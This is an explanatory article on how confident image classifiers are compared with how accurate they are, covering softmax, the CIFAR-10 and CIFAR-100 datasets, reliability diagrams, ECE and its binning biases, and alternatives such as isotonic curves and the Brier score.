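# Overconfidence in image classifiers: how training-set size and regularisation change it, and how calibration plots show it

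## Confidence scores, accuracy and the CIFAR image sets

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, truck or maple tree. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on pictures that people have labelled. With each label, the network gives a probability, called its confidence. Predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time, but often they aren't. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its predictions that are correct, and underconfident when it is lower. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major metrics for measuring this mismatch.

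The mismatch between confidence and accuracy matters most when another part of a system acts on the confidence score. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when the camera network is unsure whether something is in the way. If the network assigns 99% confidence to its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones, the car cannot use the score to decide when to rely on those sensors.

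### From an image to a confidence score

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function makes them so. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, which gives a positive number, and divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

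where $z_k$ is the logit of class *k*. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Softmax Regression*, works through a classifier with three classes. The last column below adds a variation, in which every logit is twice as large.

| Class | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Probability with logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
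| Dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here chicken, and the confidence is that probability, 0.69. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, which makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable. Doubling the logits also doubles the differences between them, and the network still predicts chicken, but with a confidence of 0.90. Doing this for every image in a test would raise all the confidence scores without changing the accuracy (the share of predictions that are correct).

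Confidence, the largest class probability, also has a minimum, which is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood or NLL, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. If the picture above shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, about 2.30. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

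Cross-entropy does not in itself favour overconfidence. Averaged over every image the network could meet, it is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The textbook's blurry photo, for example, has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt. Predicting 0.6 and 0.4 gives an expected loss of 0.67, while predicting 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.98. But training averages the loss over a finite set of images, usually with a single label on each, so the probabilities that minimise it may differ from the true ones.

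### Calibration and the signed gap

A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, since any single prediction is either right or wrong. Researchers cannot check it exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two images share the same value, so they pool predictions with similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for these pools.

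This definition covers only the top class. A stricter one, canonical calibration, requires the whole list of probabilities to be right. Suppose a network gives 60% to chicken, 30% to cat and 10% to dog for every picture in a batch, and 60% of the pictures show chickens and 40% show dogs. Its 60% confidence in chicken is right, but it should have given 0% to cat and 40% to dog. Guo and colleagues used the top-class definition, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes it as still the most prominent.

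The simplest measure of overconfidence is the signed gap:

$$\text{signed gap} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

A network with a mean confidence of 93% that labels 8,800 of 10,000 test images correctly (88%) is overconfident. Its signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is +5 percentage points. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same subtraction to language models because the most common summary number, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages absolute differences between confidence and accuracy and so loses their direction. Readers comparing papers need to check the sign convention, because *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a positive value there means underconfidence.

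A signed gap of zero doesn't prove that a model is calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a network labels half its images at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and labels the other half at 50% confidence and gets 60% right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but every score is off by ten points. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* warns of this but plays it down, with some justification, because most of the models in its experiments were either overconfident on nearly all their predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them, so the signed and unsigned errors were about the same size. *V-ECE* (2026) handles the problem more carefully for two-class tasks by splitting the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that sum to the total. The same split would give the example network five points of overconfidence and five of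 underconfidence.

Whether overconfidence or underconfidence does more harm depends on how the classifier is used. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* argues that overconfidence is worse in safety-critical work, where people want to know whether they can trust a prediction. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that underconfidence can be just as much of a problem for automatic failure detection. For instance, if a hospital sends every prediction below 70% to a doctor, an underconfident classifier will send the doctor many cases that it had classified correctly.

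### Why accuracy and calibration are separate

A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns every prediction 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. For most purposes, it is still a much worse classifier than a model that is right 95% of the time and assigns every prediction 99.9% confidence, even though the second model is overconfident by about five percentage points.

In the extreme case, a model can be calibrated while ignoring the image. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that a model which always returns the overall class frequencies is calibrated but no more accurate than chance. With ten equally common classes, it would give 10% to each and be right one time in ten. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) makes the same point with a two-class predictor that always outputs 0.5. The confidence scores from such models are useless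 for deciding which predictions to double-check, because they are the same for easy and hard images.

A poor model can therefore have a good calibration figure, so *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports accuracy as well. Guo and colleagues (2017) found an example when they compared LeNet, a small five-layer network designed in 1998, with a more modern 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. Wang's 2023 survey, *Calibration in Deep Learning*, still described deep models as primarily overconfident.

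Accuracy limits how overconfident a classifier can be. Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so mean confidence minus accuracy cannot exceed the error rate. A classifier with 95% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points, and one with 70% accuracy by at most 30.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Much of the evidence on overconfidence comes from the CIFAR image sets, two collections of small photographs made by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton and named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Each set holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is only 3,072 numbers, so researchers can train many networks with little computation, which is a large part of the sets' appeal.

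CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The classes are designed not to overlap. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same total number of images but a hundred classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Its classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The trees superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

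CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 for two reasons. A network has only 500 training images from which to learn how each class varies in angle, light and background, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. It also has to distinguish each class from 99 others, some of them similar, such as willows and other trees. Networks therefore make more mistakes on CIFAR-100, which leaves more room for overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports 94.55% accuracy for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, so the network's signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) could be at most 5.45 points. On CIFAR-100, one of the ResNets that Guo and colleagues trained in 2017 mislabelled about 27% of the test images.

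In that 2017 study, the standard 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error (ECE) of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 16.53% on CIFAR-100, and all five types of network that the researchers tried on both sets had a higher ECE on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, but the number of classes and their similarity also differ between the sets, so the comparison can't separate the causes. Isolating the effect of fewer images requires shrinking the training set while keeping the classes the same.

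### Training, validation and test images

A large network can memorise its training images, labelling every one correctly, and still fail on many new ones, so its accuracy on the training images is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore measure accuracy and confidence on test images not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

Researchers use a third group, the validation images, to make choices such as how long to train. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh explain that the test set shouldn't be used for this, because anyone who tries several settings and keeps the one with the best test result has fitted that setting to the test set, and its score will tend to be too good. CIFAR has no official validation set, so researchers set aside some of the training images. Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, used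 5,000 for validation and kept the 10,000 test images separate. On CIFAR-100, that leaves an average of 450 training images per class.

According to *Generalization in Classification* in Dive into Deep Learning, 10,000 test images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence, even in the least favourable case, a model that is right half the time. For a model with 95% accuracy, the same formula gives about 0.4 points. A single CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so the margin can be as wide as ten points, and claims about overconfidence on one class, such as willows, deserve suspicion. The textbook adds that these margins assume a fresh test set. That assumption no longer strictly holds for CIFAR, because researchers have been using its test results to guide network design for many years.

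### Regularisation

Overfitting, in the definition of Dive into Deep Learning, means fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. Regularisation is the general name for changes to training that hold this back, by restraining how closely or how confidently the network fits its training images. The common forms are these:

- Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step, much as if the loss included a penalty on their squared size; a number λ, the penalty strength, sets how hard it pulls.
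- Data augmentation shows the network altered copies of the training images, for example shifted or mirrored ones. In an early CIFAR-10 baseline that Krizhevsky reports, from the early 2010s, it cut the test error from 18% to 11%.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.
- Early stopping ends training once the error on the validation images has stopped falling.
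- Softened labels replace the usual target of 100% for the correct class with something less absolute. Label smoothing moves a small share of the target, say a tenth, from the correct class to all the classes equally, and mixup trains on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportion.

According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, weight decay, a form of regularisation, does not stop a deep network from fitting the training data perfectly at typical strengths. Two networks with different amounts of weight decay can therefore both label every training image correctly and still differ in their confidence on new ones. Wang lists limited data and a lack of appropriate regularisation among the causes of miscalibration.

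Temperature scaling corrects confidence scores after training by dividing all the logits by one number *T*, fitted on validation images. It never changes the predicted class.

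## How a reliability diagram is built, read and misread

Weight decay, a smaller training set and a fitted temperature can all widen or narrow the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers usually look for such changes in a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. The diagram comes from weather forecasting, where it shows, for example, whether rain fell on about 30% of the days with a forecast chance of 30%.

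### Building the diagram

Guo and colleagues built their diagrams in 2017 by a recipe that is still the usual one for image classifiers:

1. Run the trained network on the test images. For each image, record the confidence and whether the predicted class was correct.
2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into *M* bins of equal width (they used 15) and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
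3. In each bin, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence.
4. Plot accuracy against mean confidence, with one bar or point per bin, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal.
5. Add a histogram of the confidences, which gives the number of predictions in each bin.

In symbols, if $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin *m* and $|B_m|$ is their number, then

$$\text{acc}(B_m) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions in }B_m}{|B_m|}, \qquad \text{conf}(B_m) = \frac{\text{sum of the confidences in }B_m}{|B_m|}$$

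Some papers leave out the histogram, so readers can't tell whether a bar stands for five images or five thousand. Some bins are always empty. On CIFAR-10, confidence is at least 0.1, so the lowest of 15 bins, which ends at 0.067, never contains any images.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the *n* predictions:

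$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the distance in the worst bin, however few predictions that bin holds:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose two networks, A and B, each label 1,000 test images. Their predictions fall into three bins, and each bin has the same size and mean confidence for both networks.

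| Images in bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| All 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.765 | 0.8775 |

For network A, the distances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.15 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.12 = 0.11$$

A's signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.875 − 0.765, which is also 0.11. The two numbers are equal because A is overconfident in every bin. The bin with 750 images contributes 0.09 of the 0.11.

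For network B, the distances are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and the ECE is 0.0325. B is underconfident in the two lower bins and overconfident in the top one, so the errors almost cancel in the overall averages and the signed gap is only −0.0025. B would look almost perfectly calibrated to someone who saw only the signed gap.

The ECE is always at least as large as the size of the signed gap, and the two are equal only if every non-empty bin errs in the same direction. If a paper reports both numbers and the ECE is larger, readers can tell that some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, even without a diagram.

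### Reading the shapes

Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, because accuracy there is lower than confidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Network A's diagram lies below the diagonal throughout, and the gap grows towards the right. In *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) found that a network trained on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary labels was overconfident, while one trained after they corrupted about 30% of the labels at random was underconfident.

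Network B's diagram lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, so moving all the confidences in the same direction would not correct it. Lowering them would improve calibration in the top bin and worsen it in the other two.

Some reliability diagrams plot each bin's accuracy at the centre of the bin, which can hide overconfidence when the predictions cluster at one end. With 15 bins, the top bin, where modern networks make most of their predictions, runs from 0.933 to 1 and has its centre at 0.967. If a network's mean confidence in that bin is 0.995 and its accuracy is 0.967, plotting the accuracy at the centre puts the point on the diagonal, even though the network is overconfident by 2.8 percentage points.

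When a reliability diagram has flat-topped bars, readers need a separate mark, drawn at each bin's mean confidence, to see the calibration gap. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, proposed bars with sloping tops instead. Each top rises at 45 degrees, parallel to the diagonal, and passes through the point for the bin's mean confidence and accuracy. The vertical distance between the top and the diagonal therefore equals the bin's calibration gap all the way across the bin.

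### LeNet and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100

The best-known pair of reliability diagrams belongs to the two networks that Guo and colleagues compared in 2017, LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-100. LeNet's bars run roughly along the diagonal, and the ResNet's fall short of it. The paper's tables give these figures for the two types of network:

| | LeNet | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
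| Test error | 44.92% | 27.83% |
| ECE | 4.85% | 16.53% |
| MCE | 10.25% | 35.5% |
| NLL | 1.66 | 1.50 |

The ResNet's accuracy is 72.17%. If every bin is overconfident, as the diagram suggests, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which puts mean confidence at about 88.7%. In its worst bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 35.5 points, so a prediction there that seems fairly safe may be right only slightly more than half the time. The overconfidence arises during training, because a network that already labels its training images correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

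The ResNet is the better choice for someone who only needs labels, but the choice is harder if they also need to know which labels to distrust, at least until the ResNet's confidence has been corrected. The comparison is from 2017, and networks have changed a good deal since. *V-ECE*, a 2026 paper that reviews the literature, says later designs have only partly corrected the overconfidence.

### How the bins mislead

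Modern networks make most of their predictions with high confidence, so most bins in a typical diagram hold few images. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) observed in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that one or two bins usually contribute most of the ECE. The other bars take up most of the diagram but represent few of the predictions. Empty bins add nothing to the ECE, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out.

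Sparse bins distort the MCE most, because it ignores how many predictions each bin holds. When Guo and colleagues corrected their ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 with Bayesian Binning into Quantiles, a method that averages over many possible ways of binning, its ECE was 0.54%, the lowest of all the corrections they tried on that network. Its MCE was 72.64%, the highest. The bin with the 72.64-point gap can add at most 0.54 points to the ECE, so it holds at most 0.74% of the predictions, or 74 of the 10,000 test images, and may well hold only one or two. Guo and colleagues warn in the caption to their MCE table that the measure seems very sensitive to the binning and is poorly suited to small test sets. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves the MCE out for this reason, while granting that it can add something in high-stakes uses where rare failures matter.

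The ECE also depends on the number of bins. Nixon and colleagues constructed an example with 1,000 predictions. The network makes 450 of them with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and the other 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right. With ten bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55. The ECE is 0.003, which suggests near-perfect calibration. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups, and the ECE for the same predictions is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42, or about 0.465.

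Real data rarely behave that badly, but they can come close when the test set is small. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016. Using 9, 10 and 11 bins gave three drastically different diagrams, one with a sharp spike near 0.25 caused by a bin that held few forecasts. A researcher free to choose the number of bins could have picked the diagram that best supported the conclusion they preferred.

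Part of this sensitivity comes from how calibration error is defined and would remain with unlimited data. A network that labels half of all images correctly and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gave 0.501 to its correct predictions and 0.499 to its wrong ones, its scores would be more useful because they would separate right from wrong. But the exact calibration error would jump from 0 to about 0.5, even though no confidence had moved by more than 0.001. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, worked out in full where such jumps occur.

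### Why small test sets make the error look too large

Chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated network an ECE above zero. The accuracy in each bin will land a little above or below the confidence, and the ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. If a bin holds $n_m$ predictions with confidence *p*, and the network is perfectly calibrated, the average size of the deviation is roughly

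$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}$$

If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of 3.2 percentage points between accuracy and confidence. With 10,000 predictions, the gap is 0.32 points. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each, which increases this spurious error.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to measure the bias in the ECE. They took the distribution of confidences from a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, generated outcomes for which those confidences were perfectly calibrated, and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins on a million simulated test sets of 200 images. The ECE was systematically well above its true value of zero. Across their simulations, the upward bias grew as the true calibration error shrank. This is a problem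 because researchers mostly use the ECE to compare networks they have already tried to calibrate.

They also asked how large a test set has to be to reveal miscalibration. Detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only a miscalibration above 10% showed up reliably. These thresholds come from simulated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and from a version of the calibration error that squares the gaps before averaging, so they are only a rough guide for CIFAR.

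The bias hardly affects the comparison of LeNet and the ResNet. With 10,000 test images and 15 bins, the formula above gives at most about 1.5 points of spurious ECE, and less for a network whose predictions are mostly very confident. This is too little to explain the difference between 4.85% and 16.53%, but it makes differences of a few tenths of a point between correction methods doubtful, though many papers highlight them in bold.

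Binning can also make the ECE too low. With unlimited data, chance deviations vanish, but overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin still cancel, so the binned ECE can only equal or understate the true calibration error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes both effects. Using fewer bins hides more real error but adds less false error from chance. The best number of bins depends on the size of the test set and the true shape of the curve, which nobody knows in advance.

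### Classes whose errors cancel

Errors can also cancel between classes, even in a bin with many images. Zhao and colleagues noticed this in 2020 while comparing ordinary temperature scaling with a version that fits a separate temperature for each predicted class. They illustrate it with two classes of equal size whose predictions all fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Accuracy | Confidence with one temperature | Confidence with separate temperatures |
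|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Class 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

With a single temperature for both classes, the confidence is 0.08 too high in class 1 and 0.08 too low in class 2. With a separate temperature for each class, it is only 0.02 too high in both. When both classes go into the same bin, the single temperature's errors cancel and its ECE is zero, while the separate temperatures have an ECE of 0.02, even though their error in each class is a quarter as large.

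The overall ECE of a real network can hide opposite errors in different classes. Zhao and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels in half of CIFAR-100's classes and left the rest clean. On test images from the noisy classes, accuracy was 68.9% and mean confidence 62.7%, so the network was underconfident by about six points. On the clean classes, accuracy was 76.8% and mean confidence 78.1%, so it was slightly overconfident. The overall ECE was 3.78%.

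The obvious remedy is to compute an ECE for each class. Zhao and colleagues reported the average over all classes and the worst class's ECE, which was 36.83% in the half-noisy experiment. The worst-class figure warrants some scepticism because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. With those images divided into 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated class could get an ECE of up to about 15 points by chance. The highest ECE among a hundred classes is therefore likely to reflect chance as well as poor calibration. The average over the classes varies less, though chance inflates it too.

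Nixon and colleagues went further and scored all the probabilities that the network gives, including those for classes it did not predict. For *K* classes, their static calibration error is

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{mk}}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(m,k) - \text{conf}(m,k)\bigr|$$

Here $n_{mk}$ is the number of images whose probability for class *k* falls in bin *m*, conf(*m*, *k*) is the mean of those probabilities, and acc(*m*, *k*) is the share of those images that belong to class *k*. This measure suits a doctor who cares about the second and third most likely diagnoses. Its weakness is that the many tiny probabilities can hide miscalibration in the larger ones. On CIFAR-100, each image contributes one top probability and 99 others, most of them close to zero. Nixon and colleagues therefore also tried versions that drop every probability below a threshold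 such as 0.01.

Scoring each class separately can change how well a correction method appears to work. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy that its bin had on validation images. Nixon and colleagues found that, on a CIFAR-10 network, it cut the ordinary ECE from 2.4% to 0.7% but the class-by-class version only from 3.0% to 2.1%. Histogram binning directly reduces the gaps that the ECE measures, so a low ECE afterwards is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears.

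### Bins with equal numbers of images

The simplest fix for sparse bins is to choose boundaries that put the same number of predictions in each bin. For a confident network, this gives several narrow bins near 1, where most of the predictions are, and one or two wide bins below them.

Roelofs and colleagues compared the two kinds of bin on simulated data modelled on ten real networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Equal-count bins had the smaller bias throughout, especially on the two CIFAR sets, where most confidences are close to 1. Their preferred method also chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They reasoned that a fall in accuracy at higher confidence is probably noise. When they used the method to choose among three correction methods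 for each of the ten networks, it matched their best estimate of the right choice seven times, compared with three for the usual ECE.

Equal-count bins can hide miscalibration at low confidence. If a network makes few predictions with a confidence below 0.8, one bin may cover everything from 0.3 to 0.8, and overconfidence in one part of that range will cancel underconfidence in another. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge this. The problem matters most to someone who plans to act on the uncertain predictions, for example by sending them to a person.

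### Curves without fixed bins

In an isotonic diagram, the data determine the bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues call their version CORP, for its consistent, optimally binned and reproducible diagrams. Its only assumption is that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and it uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to find the best-fitting curve that meets this condition.

The algorithm sorts the predictions by confidence and puts each in its own bin, with an accuracy of 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Wherever a bin has a lower accuracy than the one to its left, the algorithm merges the two and gives the new bin the average accuracy of its predictions. It repeats this until no such pair remains. Suppose five predictions have confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and turn out wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The accuracies start as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. They fall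 only between 0.6 and 0.7, so those two bins merge, and the accuracies become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. On a large test set, the plot is a staircase whose flat steps are the bins. The algorithm determines the number and width of the bins, so two researchers with the same predictions will draw the same diagram.

The method assumes that the true curve never falls. If it does fall somewhere, an isotonic fit flattens the dip, and *Classifier Calibration*, a survey from 2021, warns that the fit is then suboptimal. Roelofs and colleagues argue from theory that a network trained with cross-entropy should, with enough data, have a rising curve. The assumption seems reasonable for test images that resemble the training images, but it is less safe for unfamiliar images, where a network may be most confident about some of its worst mistakes.

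Kernel smoothing produces a smooth curve instead of steps. The height of the curve at a confidence of 0.8 is an average of the outcomes of all the predictions, with more weight on those closer to 0.8. If a prediction's confidence moves from 0.799 to 0.801, the average changes slightly, whereas a bin boundary at 0.8 would put the prediction in a different bin. Choosing how quickly the weights fall off raises the same problem as choosing a bin width.

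Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, offered a rule for choosing the smoothing width. As Lane explains in his review of calibration metrics, they smooth the differences between outcome and confidence using a bell-shaped weighting, corrected at the edges 0 and 1, and set its width equal to the resulting calibration error. A computer finds this width by trying values and narrowing the range. The smoothing is therefore wider for a badly calibrated network than for a well-calibrated one. The smoothed curve shows the error much as the ordinary diagram shows the ECE. Their plotting software can still draw the binned version, but its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, labels that option "Not recommended for usage".

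*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, a 2024 paper, argues that reliability diagrams do not show sharpness, which is roughly how informative the scores remain. A correction that gives nearly every image the same confidence can look excellent on them. The paper adds sharpness to its own diagrams and reports that two correction methods were much harder to tell apart without it.

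*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* replaces averaging with a running total of outcome minus confidence, taken over the predictions in order of confidence. The total stays roughly level where the network is calibrated, falls where it is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident. There is no width to choose, but readers have to judge slopes instead of heights, and most are not used to that.

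### Error bars

A paper should show how much of the pattern in its curve could be due to chance, whichever type of curve it uses. For a binned diagram, a rough 95% error bar is two standard errors either way, or $2\sqrt{a(1-a)/n_m}$ for a bin with accuracy *a* and $n_m$ images. In network A's diagram, the lowest bin has an accuracy of 0.45 ± 0.10, so its distance of 0.05 from the diagonal could easily be due to chance. The top bin has an accuracy of 0.84 ± 0.027, so chance is unlikely to explain its distance of 0.12. The evidence that network B's curve crosses the diagonal is much weaker. Two of its three distances are barely larger than their error bars and the third is smaller, so a new set of 1,000 images might well give a different shape.

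For isotonic diagrams, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw either a consistency band around the diagonal or a confidence band around the curve. To make a consistency band, they keep the confidences, simulate new outcomes as if every confidence were exactly right, redraw the curve, and repeat this many times. If the real curve leaves the band that holds 90% of the simulated curves, chance is an unlikely explanation for its distance from the diagonal. A confidence band indicates where the true curve probably lies. Both bands assume that the test images are independent, so counting ten frames from the same video as ten images would make them too narrow.

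### How well the alternatives work

Comparing these methods requires knowing the true calibration curve, and 10,000 test images are too few to determine it. In 2022, Kängsepp and colleagues instead used CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million synthetic images on which networks perform much as they do on CIFAR-10. They estimated the true curves from a million images, then tested how closely each method could recover them from 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000. The networks' scores had already been corrected, so the remaining errors were small.

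In the CIFAR-5m test, the average distance from the true curve was 0.95 percentage points with 15 equal-count bins and 0.92 with isotonic regression. Dimitriadis and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for isotonic regression in their own simulations, where it beat every binning scheme they tried. The most accurate method in the CIFAR-5m test, at 0.63 points, fitted a continuous line made of a few straight pieces. The number of pieces was chosen by cross-validation, which fits a curve on part of the data and checks it on the rest. Isotonic regression, however, was the best at ranking six correction methods in the right order.

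*V-ECE* reduces the upward bias by learning a correction for the scores on part of the test set and measuring how much that correction helps on the rest. A correction fitted to noise does not help on new predictions, so noise no longer inflates the estimate, which now tends to be too low. In tests on two-class problems, most methods that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. However, plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins did not differ significantly from the standard V-ECE on the usual absolute error in these problems. The tests used tabular data, not images, but the top-class calibration of an image classifier is also a two-class problem, since each prediction is either right or wrong, and equal-count bins look like a sensible default for it.

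### Rankings that change with the metric

These choices matter mainly if they change how methods rank. In 2019, Nixon and colleagues tested whether they do by correcting the scores of one CIFAR-10 network with eight methods and ranking the results by 32 metrics. The metrics covered every combination of five choices: equal-width or equal-count bins, the top class or all classes, classes pooled or separate, small probabilities kept or dropped, and absolute or squared gaps.

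The ranking of the recalibration methods depended heavily on the metric. By ordinary ECE, temperature scaling came first and histogram binning done separately for each class came sixth. By adaptive calibration error, which uses equal-count bins and scores every class separately, class-by-class histogram binning came first, temperature scaling came third, and isotonic regression fell from fifth to last. Temperature scaling came first under only four of the 32 metrics, and all four use equal-width bins, score only the top class and pool the classes, as ECE does.

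The number of bins alone could also change the ranking of the methods. When the researchers varied it from 10 to 50, the average correlation between rankings was 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

The test used one network on one data set, and the differences between the better methods were small, so noise probably accounts for some of the changes in ranking. The metrics also don't all measure the same thing. Someone who uses only the top label has little reason to care about the calibration of the other nine probabilities, so temperature scaling's first place is still relevant to them. The result undermines claims that one method is "better calibrated" than another by a small margin on one metric, but not improvements as large as the drop from 16.53% to about 1% that temperature scaling achieved on Guo and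 colleagues' ResNet-110 for CIFAR-100.

### The Brier score and NLL

The ECE and its relatives ignore accuracy on purpose. Two older measures, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), take both accuracy and calibration into account. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth, averaged over images:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

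where $p_{ik}$ is the probability given to class *k* for image *i*, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The NLL is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed on test images. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a network gets its best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Neither needs bins.

The table compares three models on a ten-class problem. The first always gives 10% to every class. The second is right 95% of the time and always 99% confident, with the last 1% shared equally among the other classes. The third is also right 95% of the time, but its confidence is 99.9%.

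| Model | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every class | 0 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 95% right, 99% confident | 0.04 | 0.099 | 0.35 |
| 95% right, 99.9% confident | 0.049 | 0.100 | 0.46 |

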